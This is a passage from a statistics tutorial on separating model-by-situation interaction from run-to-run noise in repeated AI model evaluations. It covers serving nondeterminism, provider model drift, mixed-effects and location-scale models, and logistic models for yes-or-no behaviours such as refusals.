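Chen and colleagues found similarly low rates on commercial services. They ran 150 function-calling tasks ten times each at temperature zero. The number of tasks that ever switched between success and failure was one for the first model, three for the second and four for the third, or 0.7%, 2.0% and 2.7%. (Slightly rewording the requests changed far more outcomes.)

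Short answers help keep these rates low. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, one-token answers would almost always repeat, but 63% of thousand-token answers would diverge somewhere. Many of those might still earn the same score. Microsoft warns that responses are generally less repeatable when the request sets a higher limit on output length. To save computing time, Mozo Quesada and colleagues did not rerun two models that reason at length, so their 0.52% figure doesn't cover such models.

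Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the model down. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant programs, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and obtained identical outputs in 1,000 runs of the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. The programs took about 61.5% longer to produce the same amount of text. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of the serving program SGLang later reduced this slowdown to about 34%. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request for repeatable output slowed everything in its batch, and total output fell by 56%. To reduce the slowdown, *LLM-42* proposes generating text at full speed, checking it with fixed arithmetic and redoing any tokens that differ. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to controlled sizes, and achieves 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant programs.

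Researchers don't need repeatable serving to measure interaction. At ordinary temperatures, random sampling usually causes far more variation than differences in the arithmetic do, and the noise estimated from reruns includes both. Repeatable serving is most useful when each run has a different seed, because the runs are then true replicates and another laboratory can regenerate each one.

### Drift and the order of calls

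Providers also replace the models behind their services. On 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash was one of the three models that Chen and colleagues tested. Their original requests for it now go to a different model, on which setting the temperature to zero has no effect. However, their code stops the experiment if the provider reports a new model name.

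A provider can also change how a model is run without changing the model's name. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, from 2023, explains that the numerical configuration of the company's servers may change a few times a year. OpenAI introduced a code called the system fingerprint so that developers could notice these changes. The code is of limited use, since Chen and colleagues found about as much variation between runs with matching fingerprints as between runs with different ones. Still, *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changes in serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points with the model unchanged.

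A researcher who notices a model update can analyse the new version as a separate person, but an unnoticed update can produce a false interaction if she finishes each cell before starting the next. Suppose Models A and B each answer the speech prompt and the funeral prompt 50 times, and there is no true interaction. Just after Model A's speech runs, its provider updates it, and all its ratings rise by one point. The update raises Model A's funeral average by one point and leaves the other three cell averages unchanged. Subtracting the person and situation averages then leaves a false interaction of plus or minus 0.25 points in every cell. The noise within cells looks normal because each cell contains only one version, and more runs per cell would make the researcher more confident in the false interaction.

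Suppose she instead makes 50 passes, each with one run of every cell. If the update arrives after the twenty-fifth pass, both of Model A's averages rise by half a point and the false interaction disappears. The update adds 0.25 to the noise variance in each of Model A's cells, and a plot of the ratings against the pass number will show the jump. If it arrives in the middle of a pass, Model A's cells differ by at most one updated run out of 50, which shifts their averages by at most 0.02 points relative to each other. An update that specifically changes Model A's response to funerals won't average out, but she can estimate the interaction separately for the passes before and after it.

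A study should therefore complete one full pass over all the cells, including all the models, before starting the next. If it runs out of money early, it will still have almost the same number of runs in every cell. OpenAI lets developers request up to 128 responses to a prompt in a single call, which is convenient but takes every run in a cell at the same moment. Each pass should run the cells in random order, so that no cell always runs first or at the busiest time of day. The study should retry failed calls within the same pass and log the time, model name and any fingerprint for each run.

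## Estimating the interaction from repeated runs

Suppose a researcher runs prompts describing six situations five times each on four AI models and collects an anxiety rating from every run. The five ratings for one model in one situation share the same interaction and differ only in their noise. Their spread therefore measures the noise, and she can use it to calculate how much noise contributes to the variation among the five-run averages and subtract that amount.

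The analysis uses the basic model again:

$$y_{psr} = m + P_p + S_s + I_{ps} + e_{psr}$$

The persons are now AI models, and $r$ numbers the runs within a cell. In the random-effects version of this equation, the researcher treats each effect as a draw from a distribution with mean zero and estimates its variance. Engineers use the same equation to check their instruments. In course notes from Purdue University, for example, several operators measure the same manufactured parts more than once. The variation between repeated measurements is the instrument's repeatability, and the differences between operators, including their interaction with the parts, are its reproducibility.

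The method assumes that the runs in a cell are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and that the effects are independent of each other. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes both assumptions in a similar analysis of AI evaluations. The standard analysis also assumes that the noise variance is the same in every cell, which is often false for language models. The usual tests and intervals require normal distributions, but the estimate itself doesn't.

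Researchers tend to pick well-known AI models, so the four in a study are seldom a random sample. Notes from the University of Toronto describe a version of the analysis in which one factor is fixed, meaning that the researcher cares only about the levels she tested, while the interaction stays random. The expected values for interaction and noise are the same as in the fully random version, so her estimate of the interaction doesn't change. But she has less reason to expect the same figure for four other models.

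### Deriving the estimator

Let there be $a$ models, $b$ situations and $n$ runs per cell. Averaging the runs in a cell leaves the interaction as it was and divides the noise variance by $n$. The researcher then subtracts the model and situation averages from each cell average, as in the hand calculation with Lakey's nine scores:

$$d_{ps} = \bar{y}_{ps} - \bar{y}_{p} - \bar{y}_{s} + \bar{y}$$

These deviations add up to zero in every row and column, so only $(a-1)(b-1)$ of them are free to vary. Dividing the sum of their squares by that number gives a variance whose expected value is $\sigma^2_I + \sigma^2_e/n$. By convention, statisticians multiply this by $n$ and call the result the interaction mean square:

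$$MS_I = \frac{n\sum d_{ps}^2}{(a-1)(b-1)}, \qquad E(MS_I) = \sigma^2_e + n\sigma^2_I$$

The within-cell mean square comes from the distances between single runs and their own cell's average:

$$MS_e = \frac{\sum (y_{psr} - \bar{y}_{ps})^2}{ab(n-1)}, \qquad E(MS_e) = \sigma^2_e$$

Subtracting one from the other removes the noise, and dividing by $n$ gives the interaction variance:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2_I = \frac{MS_I - MS_e}{n}$$

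Brennan uses a formula of the same form for the interaction between student and essay prompt, with the number of raters in place of the number of runs.

For a worked example, take the psychologist's figures of 0.15 for interaction and 0.60 for noise, and add 0.05 for differences between models and 0.20 for differences between situations. The variances then add up to 1.00. With four models, six situations and five runs, the expected mean squares are:

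| Source | Degrees of freedom | Expected mean square | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | $a-1 = 3$ | $\sigma^2_e + n\sigma^2_I + bn\sigma^2_P$ | 2.85 |
| Situation | $b-1 = 5$ | $\sigma^2_e + n\sigma^2_I + an\sigma^2_S$ | 5.35 |
| Model × situation | $(a-1)(b-1) = 15$ | $\sigma^2_e + n\sigma^2_I$ | 1.35 |
| Runs within cells | $ab(n-1) = 96$ | $\sigma^2_e$ | 0.60 |

The estimator returns (1.35 − 0.60)/5 = 0.15, the true interaction variance. With one run per cell, the researcher would get a combined variance of 0.75 and couldn't separate the interaction from the noise. Averaging five runs and skipping the subtraction is also an easy mistake, because a table of averages looks like a finished result. A fifth of the noise variance remains in the averages, so the deviations among them have a variance of 0.15 + 0.60/5 = 0.27, almost twice the true interaction variance.

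Even a very large study has the same problem in its highest-order interaction if it runs each cell only once. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) crosses 1,000 complaints with 36 personas, two sets of rewritten texts and six orders of the answer options, which makes 432,000 cells with one score each. The four-way interaction therefore can't be separated from the noise, but together they account for only 3.8% of the variance within complaints. When the remainder is this small, neither part can be large, and one run per cell is good enough.

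To test for an interaction, the researcher divides the interaction mean square by the within-cell mean square. LibreTexts' *Random Effects in Factorial and Nested Designs* explains that this denominator is used because the two mean squares have the same expected value when there is no interaction. In the example, F = 1.35/0.60 = 2.25 with 15 and 96 degrees of freedom. If there were no interaction, 5% of studies would produce a ratio above 1.77, so 2.25 would be significant (p of about .01).

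The test for average differences between models needs the interaction mean square as its denominator instead. This gives 2.85/1.35 = 2.11, well short of the 3.29 needed with 3 and 15 degrees of freedom. Dividing by the within-cell mean square would give 4.75, which looks clearly significant but only shows that the models differ on average over these six situations. The order of the models might change with another six.

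### Fitting a mixed model

Most researchers now let software do this with a mixed model, a regression that contains both fixed effects, such as the overall mean, and random effects, such as those of models and situations. A common choice is the lme4 package for the programming language R, which *Fitting Linear Mixed-Effects Models using lme4* (2014) describes. The data need one row per run, with columns for the score, the model and the situation. The whole analysis is then one line:

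```
lmer(score ~ 1 + (1 | model) + (1 | situation) + (1 | model:situation), data = runs)
```

The `1` after the tilde is the overall mean. Each term in brackets adds a random effect with its own variance, and `model:situation` gives every cell its own effect, which is the interaction. lme4 includes the noise term automatically. With only one run per cell, it stops with an error because there are as many interaction effects as scores.

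By default, lme4 uses restricted maximum likelihood (REML). Ordinary maximum likelihood finds the variances that would make the data most probable, but it doesn't account for estimating the mean from the same data. This makes some variance estimates too small, much as dividing by four instead of three does for the variance of a sample of four numbers. REML corrects for this. It gives exactly the same estimates as the mean squares when every cell has the same number of runs and none of the mean-square estimates is negative.

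Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, used lme4 to fit this equation to ratings of words, which took the place of situations. Ten open-weight models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting or how masculine a word is, with five runs per word at a temperature of 1. Each scale had about 5.4 million ratings, but the method works with far fewer, and the formula is the same for 120 ratings.

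For a Bayesian version, the researcher can replace `lmer` with `brm`, from the package brms. *Advanced Bayesian Multilevel Modeling with the R Package brms* (Bürkner, 2017) explains that the package's formulas extend those of lme4. The program combines the data with a prior, a distribution describing which values are plausible beforehand, and returns a posterior distribution for each variance. The posterior shows how uncertain each variance is, which is useful when there are few AI models. But the prior then has considerable influence, so the researcher should check whether a different one changes the answer. With one run per cell, brms may still return separate estimates for interaction and noise, but the separation comes entirely from the prior.

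### Formulas that merge the components

It's easy to leave a term out of the formula, and the program won't object. This table shows what three versions would return on average in the worked example:

| Random effects in the formula | Model | Situation | Interaction | Cell | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, situation and interaction | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | – | 0.60 |
| Model and situation only | 0.07 | 0.23 | – | – | 0.70 |
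| Cell only | – | – | – | 0.36 | 0.60 |

If the equation has no interaction term, most of the interaction is counted as noise, and a little is counted in the other two components. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) fits an equation like this, with separate effects for brand, language, provider and prompt but no interactions. It rightly warns that the residual isn't only noise from repeated runs, but readers who see only the percentages could miss this.

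Treating each combination of model and prompt as a level of one random factor causes the opposite problem. The noise comes out right, but the cell component contains differences between models, differences between prompts and the interaction. (It is 0.36 here and not the full 0.40 because cells that share a model or a situation differ less from each other.)

Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, proposes a protocol for asking language models the same question repeatedly to find out which brands they recommend. Its main equation has separate effects for questions, models and their interaction, but the reported variance components come from a simpler fit whose only random effect is the cell, meaning the pairing of a question with a model. In one data set, three models answered 250 questions five times each. Each answer's score was the logarithm of the number of brands it named, with 0.5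 added to the number before taking the logarithm to allow for zeros. The cell variance was 0.414 and the noise variance 0.080, so cells accounted for 83.8% of the total.

Some questions invite longer lists of brands from every model, which could produce a large cell share by itself, so it would be wrong to read the 83.8% as all interaction. Żatuchin also fitted each model separately and found cell variances of 0.378, 0.371 and 0.452. Their average, 0.400, is close to the 0.414 for all models together, so average differences between the models probably contribute little. The rest combines question differences and interaction in unknown proportions. Because all three models received the same questions, the data could separate the two with a one-line change to the code.

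The simpler fit suits the question in *The Dice Roll Method*, which is how many runs a reliable cell average needs. The paper's intervals are more doubtful, because Żatuchin computed them by resampling whole cells as if they were independent, although cells for the same question share that question's effect. Readers should use the corrected second version, because the variance components in the first came from synthetic data that a notebook had loaded by mistake.

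### Negative estimates and intervals

The estimator gives a negative number whenever the interaction mean square is smaller than the within-cell mean square, although a variance can't be negative. In the four-by-six design, this happens in slightly more than half of studies if there is no true interaction, and in about 4% if the true interaction is 0.15.

A slightly negative estimate means that the data show no sign of an interaction. REML doesn't allow negative variances, so lme4 reports zero and prints a message about a "singular" fit. Zero is a reasonable report for one study, but averaging these zeros with the positive estimates for twenty behaviours would bias the average upwards. To calculate that average, the researcher should keep the negative estimates from the mean-square formula.

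A strongly negative estimate suggests that the equation is wrong. For example, if a researcher makes five passes over all the cells, as good practice requires, and every rating drifts upwards from one pass to the next, the drift spreads out the runs within each cell. It also raises all the cell averages equally, without adding to the interaction, so the formula subtracts too much. Adding a random effect for the pass, `(1 | pass)`, corrects this if the drift was the same in every cell.

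Positive estimates are uncertain too. In the worked example, the researcher divides the F ratio of 2.25 by 1.97 and by 0.40, the points that cut off 2.5% of the F distribution at each end. Subtracting one from each result and dividing by five gives a range of 0.03 to 0.91 for the ratio of interaction variance to noise variance. Multiplying by the noise variance of 0.60 gives a 95% interval for the interaction variance of about 0.02 to 0.55. Such a study establishes that there is some interaction but gives only a rough idea of its size. Extra runs would help only up to a point, because even if every cell were measured perfectly, the researcher would have only 15 independent deviations from which to estimate the interaction variance.

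For unbalanced data, a parametric bootstrap is more convenient. It simulates many data sets from the fitted equation, refits the equation to each one, and takes the interval from the spread of the estimates. Intervals for variances are usually lopsided, so "0.15 plus or minus two standard errors" is a poor summary and may extend below zero.

### Simulating data without an interaction

Simulation can also show how much interaction the analysis would find if there were none. Kriegmair and Wulff did this for each of their 14 scales. After fitting the full equation, they drew new word effects and model effects from distributions with the estimated variances, then added new noise but no interaction. They fitted the full equation to these artificial ratings, so any interaction in the result was spurious. They repeated this 100 times and counted how often the spurious interaction was as large as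 the one estimated from the real ratings.

The spurious interactions accounted for less than 0.033% of the variance, while the real ones averaged 16.9%. With millions of ratings per scale, though, almost any real interaction would have exceeded the spurious ones, so the 16.9% is more informative than the test result.

In a small study, chance alone can produce a much larger interaction estimate. If the four-by-six design were simulated with no interaction, the estimate would be zero or less in over half of the simulations and more than 0.09 in 5% of them. An estimate of 0.08 from such a study is therefore weak evidence of any interaction, although it would make up about a tenth of the variance.

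The simulated noise must have the variance estimated by the full equation. A variance estimate from a fit without an interaction term already includes most of the interaction, so using it will make the simulated data noisier than the real data. If the real runs were in batches or passes, the simulation should reproduce them. A significant result shows only that the pattern recurs with the same prompts, and the pattern may still be a reaction to their exact wording.

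### Missing runs and empty cells

Some runs fail and some answers contain no usable score, so cells can end up with different numbers of runs. The mean-square formulas above require equal numbers, but REML and Bayesian fits don't. They give less weight to a cell with three runs than to one with five. They still work if a cell has no runs, but its estimated interaction will then be close to zero only because it has no data.

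Runs don't go missing at random. A model may refuse to answer in the situations where it would differ most from other models. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) asks each question ten times and calculates a standard deviation for each model and question. If fewer than two answers are valid, it marks the standard deviation as undefined. This is the right choice because recording a zero would make a model that always refuses look perfectly consistent.

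In Żatuchin's data set of 250 questions, 136 of the 3,750 answers were empty, all from GPT-5.2. Żatuchin treated them as missing. Counting them as answers with no brands raised the estimated noise variance from 0.080 to 0.111. Neither choice is obviously correct, since an empty answer might be a technical fault or a way of declining to recommend anything. Żatuchin reported both estimates, so readers can see how much the result depends on this choice. Where refusals are common, it's better to treat whether the model answered as a separate yes-or-no behaviour and analyse it on its own.

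Retrying failed runs can also change what the study measures. When an answer was outside the scale, Kriegmair and Wulff sent the prompt again with a reminder of the permitted range. They reran other failures at a slightly higher temperature, and gave a new explanation of the task to models that refused. The retried runs are therefore not exact replicates of the others in their cells. After exclusions, less than 3% of the ratings on any scale were missing, so retries probably made little difference to the totals, but they could matter more for a word that models often refused to rate.

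### Estimates for single cells

A variance component describes all the cells together, but a researcher may also want to know about one of them. Suppose Model A's average over five funeral runs is 0.9 points higher than the model and situation averages predict. Part of this is probably luck. The best estimate of the lasting part multiplies the deviation by

$$k = \frac{\sigma^2_I}{\sigma^2_I + \sigma^2_e/n}$$

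which is 0.15/0.27 = 0.56 here. The estimate shrinks from 0.9 to 0.5. With a single run, it would shrink to 0.18, and with twenty runs only to 0.75.

Mixed-model programs calculate these shrunken estimates, which are called best linear unbiased predictions, or BLUPs. (Their values differ slightly from this formula's because the programs also attribute part of each model's and each situation's average to the interaction.) Shrinkage is most useful when the researcher is looking for cells with unusually large deviations. The largest of 24 deviations is probably large partly because the noise was in the same direction as the interaction, so it will usually be smaller in a new set of runs.

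However, shrunken estimates can't replace the variance component. In the example, the variance component is 0.15. The variance of the raw deviations is too large, at 0.27, and the variance of the shrunken estimates is too small, at about 0.08. A chart of shrunken estimates will make the models look more alike than they are.

### Run-to-run spread as behaviour

Some people object to calling the variation between runs noise. Żatuchin writes that it is "not noise to be averaged away" but a basic property of how language models generate text. If a model answers the funeral prompt calmly on one run and panics on the next, its behavior includes both responses. The average of the two may describe an answer it never gives.

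Personality psychology has a well-developed version of this view. In *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), William Fleeson proposes describing a trait as a distribution of behaviour rather than a single level. In the kind of study he describes, participants carry a handheld computer for a few weeks. Several times a day, they rate how extraverted, agreeable and so on they are being at that moment, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each person's ratings on a trait form a distribution with its own centre and spread.

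Fleeson found that the typical person varied more from moment to moment than people differed from each other on average. Bauditz and colleagues cite similar results, in which differences between people made up only 18% to 33% of the variance in momentary behaviour. Yet people's averages in one week correlated at about .9 with their averages in another. Fleeson concludes that both sides of the person-situation debate were right, the situation side about single moments and the person side about averages. He adds that people also differ reliably in how variable they are, so variability may itself be a personality trait. *Whole Trait Theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2014) combines this description of traits with an account of the mechanisms that make people react differently to situations.

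Fleeson's distributions combine the effects of situations, the interaction and run-to-run noise, because a participant's week includes parties, seminars and evenings alone. In the worked example, their spread would be 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.60 = 0.95 of a total variance of 1.00. A closer human parallel to run-to-run noise is the spread of one person's behaviour within one kind of situation. *Behavioral Variability as a Function of People, Situation, and Their Interaction* criticises earlier research for treating this spread as error. In two studies that followed people through daily life, some situations made people more consistent and others less so, and the effect depended on their traits. But the situations did change, so some of the spread may come from differences between events of the same kind.

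The objection is right about the spread, but subtracting noise is still correct when the question is about averages. Whether Model A is more anxious than expected at funerals depends on its average over all the runs it could produce, and chance variation among five runs adds error to the estimate of that average. For some purposes, though, the spread matters more than the average. Suppose two models both average 5.9 on the funeral prompt, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 2. If the ratings are roughly normal, about 1% of the first model's ratings exceed 7.5, compared with about 21% of the second's. Comparing averages would miss this difference, which matters a lot to someone worried about extreme responses.

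### When the noise differs between cells

A location-scale model estimates averages and spreads together. The location part is the equation already given. The scale part lets each cell have its own noise standard deviation, $\omega_{ps}$, and describes it in the same way:

$$\log \omega_{ps} = g + A_p + B_s + C_{ps}$$

Here $g$ sets the typical amount of noise, $A_p$ makes a model more or less variable everywhere, and $B_s$ makes a situation produce more or less variable responses from every model. $C_{ps}$ is an interaction in the spread, as when one model is erratic only about funerals. The logarithm ensures that the standard deviation is always positive. In brms, the researcher adds a second formula for `sigma`, the program's name for the noise standard deviation:

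```
brm(bf(score ~ 1 + (1 | model) + (1 | situation) + (1 | model:situation),
       sigma ~ 1 + (1 | model) + (1 | situation) + (1 | model:situation)),
    data = runs)
```

Noise seems to differ between language models. In Żatuchin's separate fits, the noise variance was 0.052 for GPT-5.2, 0.069 for Gemini and 0.115 for Perplexity, although the low figure for GPT-5.2 excludes its empty answers.

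If every cell has the same number of runs, unequal noise does little harm to the estimate of the interaction variance. Both mean squares weight the cells equally, so both contain the average noise variance, which still cancels on average. This is reassuring about Kriegmair and Wulff's results, since their data were nearly balanced. But the F test and the intervals based on it are no longer accurate, because a few noisy cells can dominate the interaction mean square.

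Assuming equal noise across cells distorts the estimates for single cells more. Suppose two cells both deviate by 0.9 over five runs, but the noise variance is 0.20 in one and 1.00 in the other. If the researcher assumes 0.60 for both, she shrinks both deviations to 0.50. Using each cell's own noise variance gives roughly 0.71 for the less noisy cell and 0.39 for the noisier one.

Unequal noise also becomes a serious problem for the variance estimate if noisy cells have fewer runs. For example, suppose half of the cells have a noise variance of 0.20 and ten runs, while the other half have a noise variance of 1.00 and only two usable runs. The noise remaining in the cell averages has a mean variance of (0.02 + 0.50)/2 = 0.26. Pooling the within-cell variances gives 0.28, because most of the repeated runs are in quiet cells, and an analysis based on that figure would subtract only 0.08. It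 would report an interaction of about 0.33 when the true value is 0.15. The researcher can avoid this by subtracting each cell's own noise:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2_I = \frac{\sum d_{ps}^2}{(a-1)(b-1)} - \frac{1}{ab}\sum \frac{s_{ps}^2}{n_{ps}}$$

Here $s^2_{ps}$ is the variance among the $n_{ps}$ runs in a cell, and every cell's average counts equally in $d_{ps}$. The formula requires at least two runs in every cell, but the noise and the number of runs can differ between cells.

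Jeanselme, Palma and Barrett (2025), in *Assessing the impact of variance heterogeneity and misspecification in mixed-effects location-scale models*, tested the effects of such errors on simulated patients with varying numbers of visits. Age affected both the average outcome and the noise, which also varied between patients. An ordinary mixed model estimated the effect of age correctly on average, but less precisely than the location-scale model did. The ordinary model's 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time, and its estimates of how much patients differed were biased.

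They also found that mistakes in the location part distort the scale part. When they left age out of the equation for the averages, the estimates of spread were wrong even though the scale equation was correct. Leaving age out of the scale equation instead made the estimated effect of age less precise but didn't bias it. For AI models, the interaction must therefore stay in the location part, because without it a model with an unusual but perfectly repeatable profile would look erratic.

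Estimating the spread of a single cell takes many runs. With five runs, a cell's estimated standard deviation is typically too high or too low by a factor of about 1.4, so differences between cells are mostly chance. With fifty runs, the typical error is about 10%. Five runs per cell are often still enough to compare models' average noise, because each average uses a model's runs in all six situations.

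A rating scale with fixed ends also limits how much ratings can vary. On a scale from 1 to 9, the standard deviation can be as high as 4 if the average is 5, but no higher than 1.9 if the average is 8.5. A model may therefore look steady about funerals only because its ratings are near the top. *How Stable, Really?* describes studies in which people's variability was negatively correlated with their trait levels, and the limits of the scale could explain part of that correlation. *Sophisticated Statistics Cannot Compensate for Method Effects If Quantifiable Structure Is Compromised* uses a relative variability index, which divides the observed variability by the maximum possible for that average. A standard deviation of 0.7 is 18% of the maximum at an average of 5 and 36% at 8.5, so if two models had that same standard deviation, the one with ratings near the top would be more variable by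 this measure.

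## Yes-or-no behaviours

Researchers score many of the behaviours they care most about as 0 or 1, such as whether a model refuses a request, lies, or passes a test. They can still average these scores, which gives the proportion of ones. But a single 0 or 1 contains very little information, and the amount of noise in the scores depends on that proportion.

### Two explanations for the same answers

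Suppose four models each receive six requests once, and about half of the 24 responses are refusals, in no obvious pattern. The variance could be all interaction, with each model always responding the same way to a given request. Model A might always refuse to explain how to pick a lock and always agree to write a cruel joke, while Model B does the reverse, as if one coin toss had fixed the response for each pair of model and request. The variance could also be all noise, with every model refusing every request half the time. In both cases, single runs are equivalent to 24 fair coin tosses, so no analysis of them can tell the two cases apart.

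With one run per cell, a very large table of numerical scores might hint at how much of the variation is interaction and how much is noise, if the two had distributions of different shapes. Yes-or-no results offer no such hint, because the average of a set of zeros and ones fully determines its distribution. If the model and situation averages predict a 50% chance of refusal, single runs will show refusals half the time whether all such cells have a 50% chance, half have a 0% chance and half 100%, or the chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

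Running every cell twice is enough to separate the two cases. The two runs agree in 100% of cells if every cell is consistent, and in about 50% if every run is a coin toss. Most real data will fall between the two. For example, if the refusal rate is 90% in half the cells and 10% in the other half, the two runs agree in 82% of cells.

### Binomial noise

In a cell where the model refuses with probability $p$, the variance between runs is $p(1-p)$. This binomial noise is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, 0.09 when $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9, and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01. Wang shows that the total variance of zeros and ones is the variance of the underlying probabilities plus the average binomial noise. In the example, the total is 0.25 in both cases, but it is divided differently between the two parts.

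Suppose a model refuses in 7 of 10 runs. Squaring 0.7 gives 0.49 as an estimate of $p^2$, but this is too high on average. The unbiased estimate for $k$ refusals in $n$ runs is

$$\widehat{p^2} = \frac{k(k-1)}{n(n-1)} = \frac{7 \times 6}{10 \times 9} = 0.467$$

If a model refuses with probability $p$, the chance that two separate runs both end in refusal is $p^2$. With seven refusals in ten runs, 42 of the 90 ordered pairs of different runs are both refusals, so the estimate of $p^2$ is 0.467. Squaring 0.7 also counts the ten pairs in which a run is matched with itself. Those pairs always agree, which biases the estimate of $p^2$ upwards. Subtracting 0.467 from 0.7 gives an unbiased estimate of the noise variance, 0.233, whereas the naive $0.7 \times 0.3$ gives 0.21.

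This correction matters because the naive formula underestimates the noise on average in every cell, so adding cells doesn't remove the error. With two runs per cell, the formula gives, on average, only half of the true noise.

To estimate the interaction, the researcher can use the earlier formula for cells with unequal noise. If each of the $a$ models gets $n$ runs in each of the $b$ situations, it becomes

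$$\hat{\sigma}^2_I = \frac{\sum d_{ps}^2}{(a-1)(b-1)} - \frac{1}{ab}\sum \frac{\hat{p}_{ps}(1-\hat{p}_{ps})}{n-1}$$

where $\hat{p}_{ps}$ is the proportion of refusals in a cell and $d_{ps}$ is its deviation, as before. Here is a small example with ten runs per cell:

| | Lock-picking | Cruel joke | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Situation average | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

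Every cell is 0.15 above or below what the averages predict. The squares add up to 0.09, and with one degree of freedom this is also the variance. The noise remaining in the proportions is 0.21/9 for Model A's cells and 0.24/9 for Model B's, or 0.025 on average. The estimated interaction variance is therefore 0.065. (Four cells are far too few for a trustworthy estimate.)

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) made a similar subtraction with programming problems. They gave 16 models 99 problems under two prompts, with five runs each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. Among the 14 models with consistent settings, lasting differences between problems made up a median of 74% of the variance. Zhou and colleagues analysed each model separately, so this share combines general difficulty with interaction, as in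 Żatuchin's separate fits.

They also show that if a researcher treats the 495 runs of one model under one prompt as 495 independent trials, the confidence interval is about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems, because running one problem five times doesn't sample five problems. The same interval is about twice as wide as it should be for performance on these 99 problems, because it counts the differences between them as noise. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes an extreme version of the first mistake. If every rerun returns the same answers, a researcher who counts reruns as new trials can make a p-value as small as she likes, even though the reruns add no information.

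### The logistic mixed model

A mixed model for numerical scores can predict a probability above 1 or below 0. The logistic mixed model avoids this by working with the log odds, or logit, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and as the probability approaches 0 or 1, the logit goes to minus or plus infinity. The equation is

$$y_{psr} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_{ps}), \qquad \log\frac{p_{ps}}{1-p_{ps}} = m + P_p + S_s + I_{ps}$$

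The first part means that each run is a 1 with probability $p_{ps}$ and otherwise a 0. The second part has the usual person, situation and interaction effects but no noise term, because the probability already determines the noise. In lme4 the researcher writes:

```
glmer(refused ~ 1 + (1 | model) + (1 | situation) + (1 | model:situation),
      family = binomial, data = runs)
```

The same statistical model can be described using hidden scores. Each run's hidden score is $m + P_p + S_s + I_{ps}$ plus random noise from a logistic distribution, and the AI model refuses whenever the score is above zero. The variance of this noise is fixed by convention at π²/3, or about 3.29. Nobody observes the hidden scores, so their unit is arbitrary, and fixing the noise variance sets the unit for everything else. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which studies how AI models give in to pressure from users,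 reports a variance of 2.745 between test items. This is 45% of the sum of 2.745 and 3.29, although the paper describes it as 45% of the residual variance alone.

Hidden scores also help explain why single runs can't reveal the cell effect. The researcher sees only whether the whole hidden score is above zero, whereas a numerical score would show her the sum of interaction and noise. Suppose she raises the interaction variance from 0 to 1 and makes the model and situation effects about 16% larger. The predicted chances of refusal hardly change, so both versions fit single-run data about equally well. She would need a second run to tell them apart, because they predict different rates of agreement between runs.

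When each cell has only one run, `glmer` still returns an estimate, whereas the numerical version stops with an error. The `glmer` estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed shapes of the distributions.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* notes that statistical models of this family are still largely absent from AI evaluation. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, released software for fitting them to evaluations with repeated attempts at each item. The largest published example with a cell effect is probably in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, by Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026). They analysed 29,923 attempts by 54 AI models at 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks, each attempt scored as solved or not. The AI models worked through 13 scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools and act on the results.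 The Bayesian logistic mixed model had ten random effects, including the cell effect for each pairing of a task with an AI model.

The effects of these pairings had a standard deviation of 0.88 on the logit scale, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.01. A pairing one standard deviation above average would raise a model's chance of solving a task from 50% to 71%. The standard deviation was similar for general differences between models (0.78) and much larger for differences between tasks within a benchmark (2.41).

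However, exact reruns were rare in these data. Most repeated attempts by a model at a task used a different scaffold, and about 32% of the model-task pairings had only one attempt. The 0.88 therefore describes patterns that recur across scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues could not separate effects specific to one combination of task, model and scaffold from run-to-run noise. Adding a random effect for each combination barely changed their reliability estimates. They recommend including it in studies that have several runs.

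The size of the task-by-model component also depends heavily on the estimation method. If we square the standard deviations from the Bayesian fit and add 3.29 for the noise, this component makes up about 4% of the total variance. Hardy and colleagues also refitted the data many times by non-Bayesian methods, leaving out one AI model each time, and the component's share was never above 0.4%. Dropping one AI model out of 54 can't explain a tenfold difference. The fitting method probably matters this much because there are so few attempts per pairing.

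*RefusalBench* (2026) has the opposite limitation. It repeated its biology prompts, but its regression includes no model-by-prompt interaction term. The paper describes a mixed model as unnecessary on the grounds that the prompt accounts for only 2.2% of the variance in refusals. The interaction could still be large. In the example with perfectly consistent cells, the requests hardly differ on average, yet the interaction accounts for all the variance.

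### Interaction depends on the scale

Suppose two models receive a request to help pick the lock of the user's own house and then of a neighbour's house. Their refusal rates are:

| | Own house | Neighbour's house | Rise in probability | Rise in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 1 |

On the logit scale, both models change by the same amount, so there is no interaction. In probabilities, Model A's rise is more than three times as large, and every cell is 0.04 away from the value predicted from the averages. Both descriptions are correct. More runs would give more precise estimates of the four probabilities, but the interaction would still appear on one scale and not the other.

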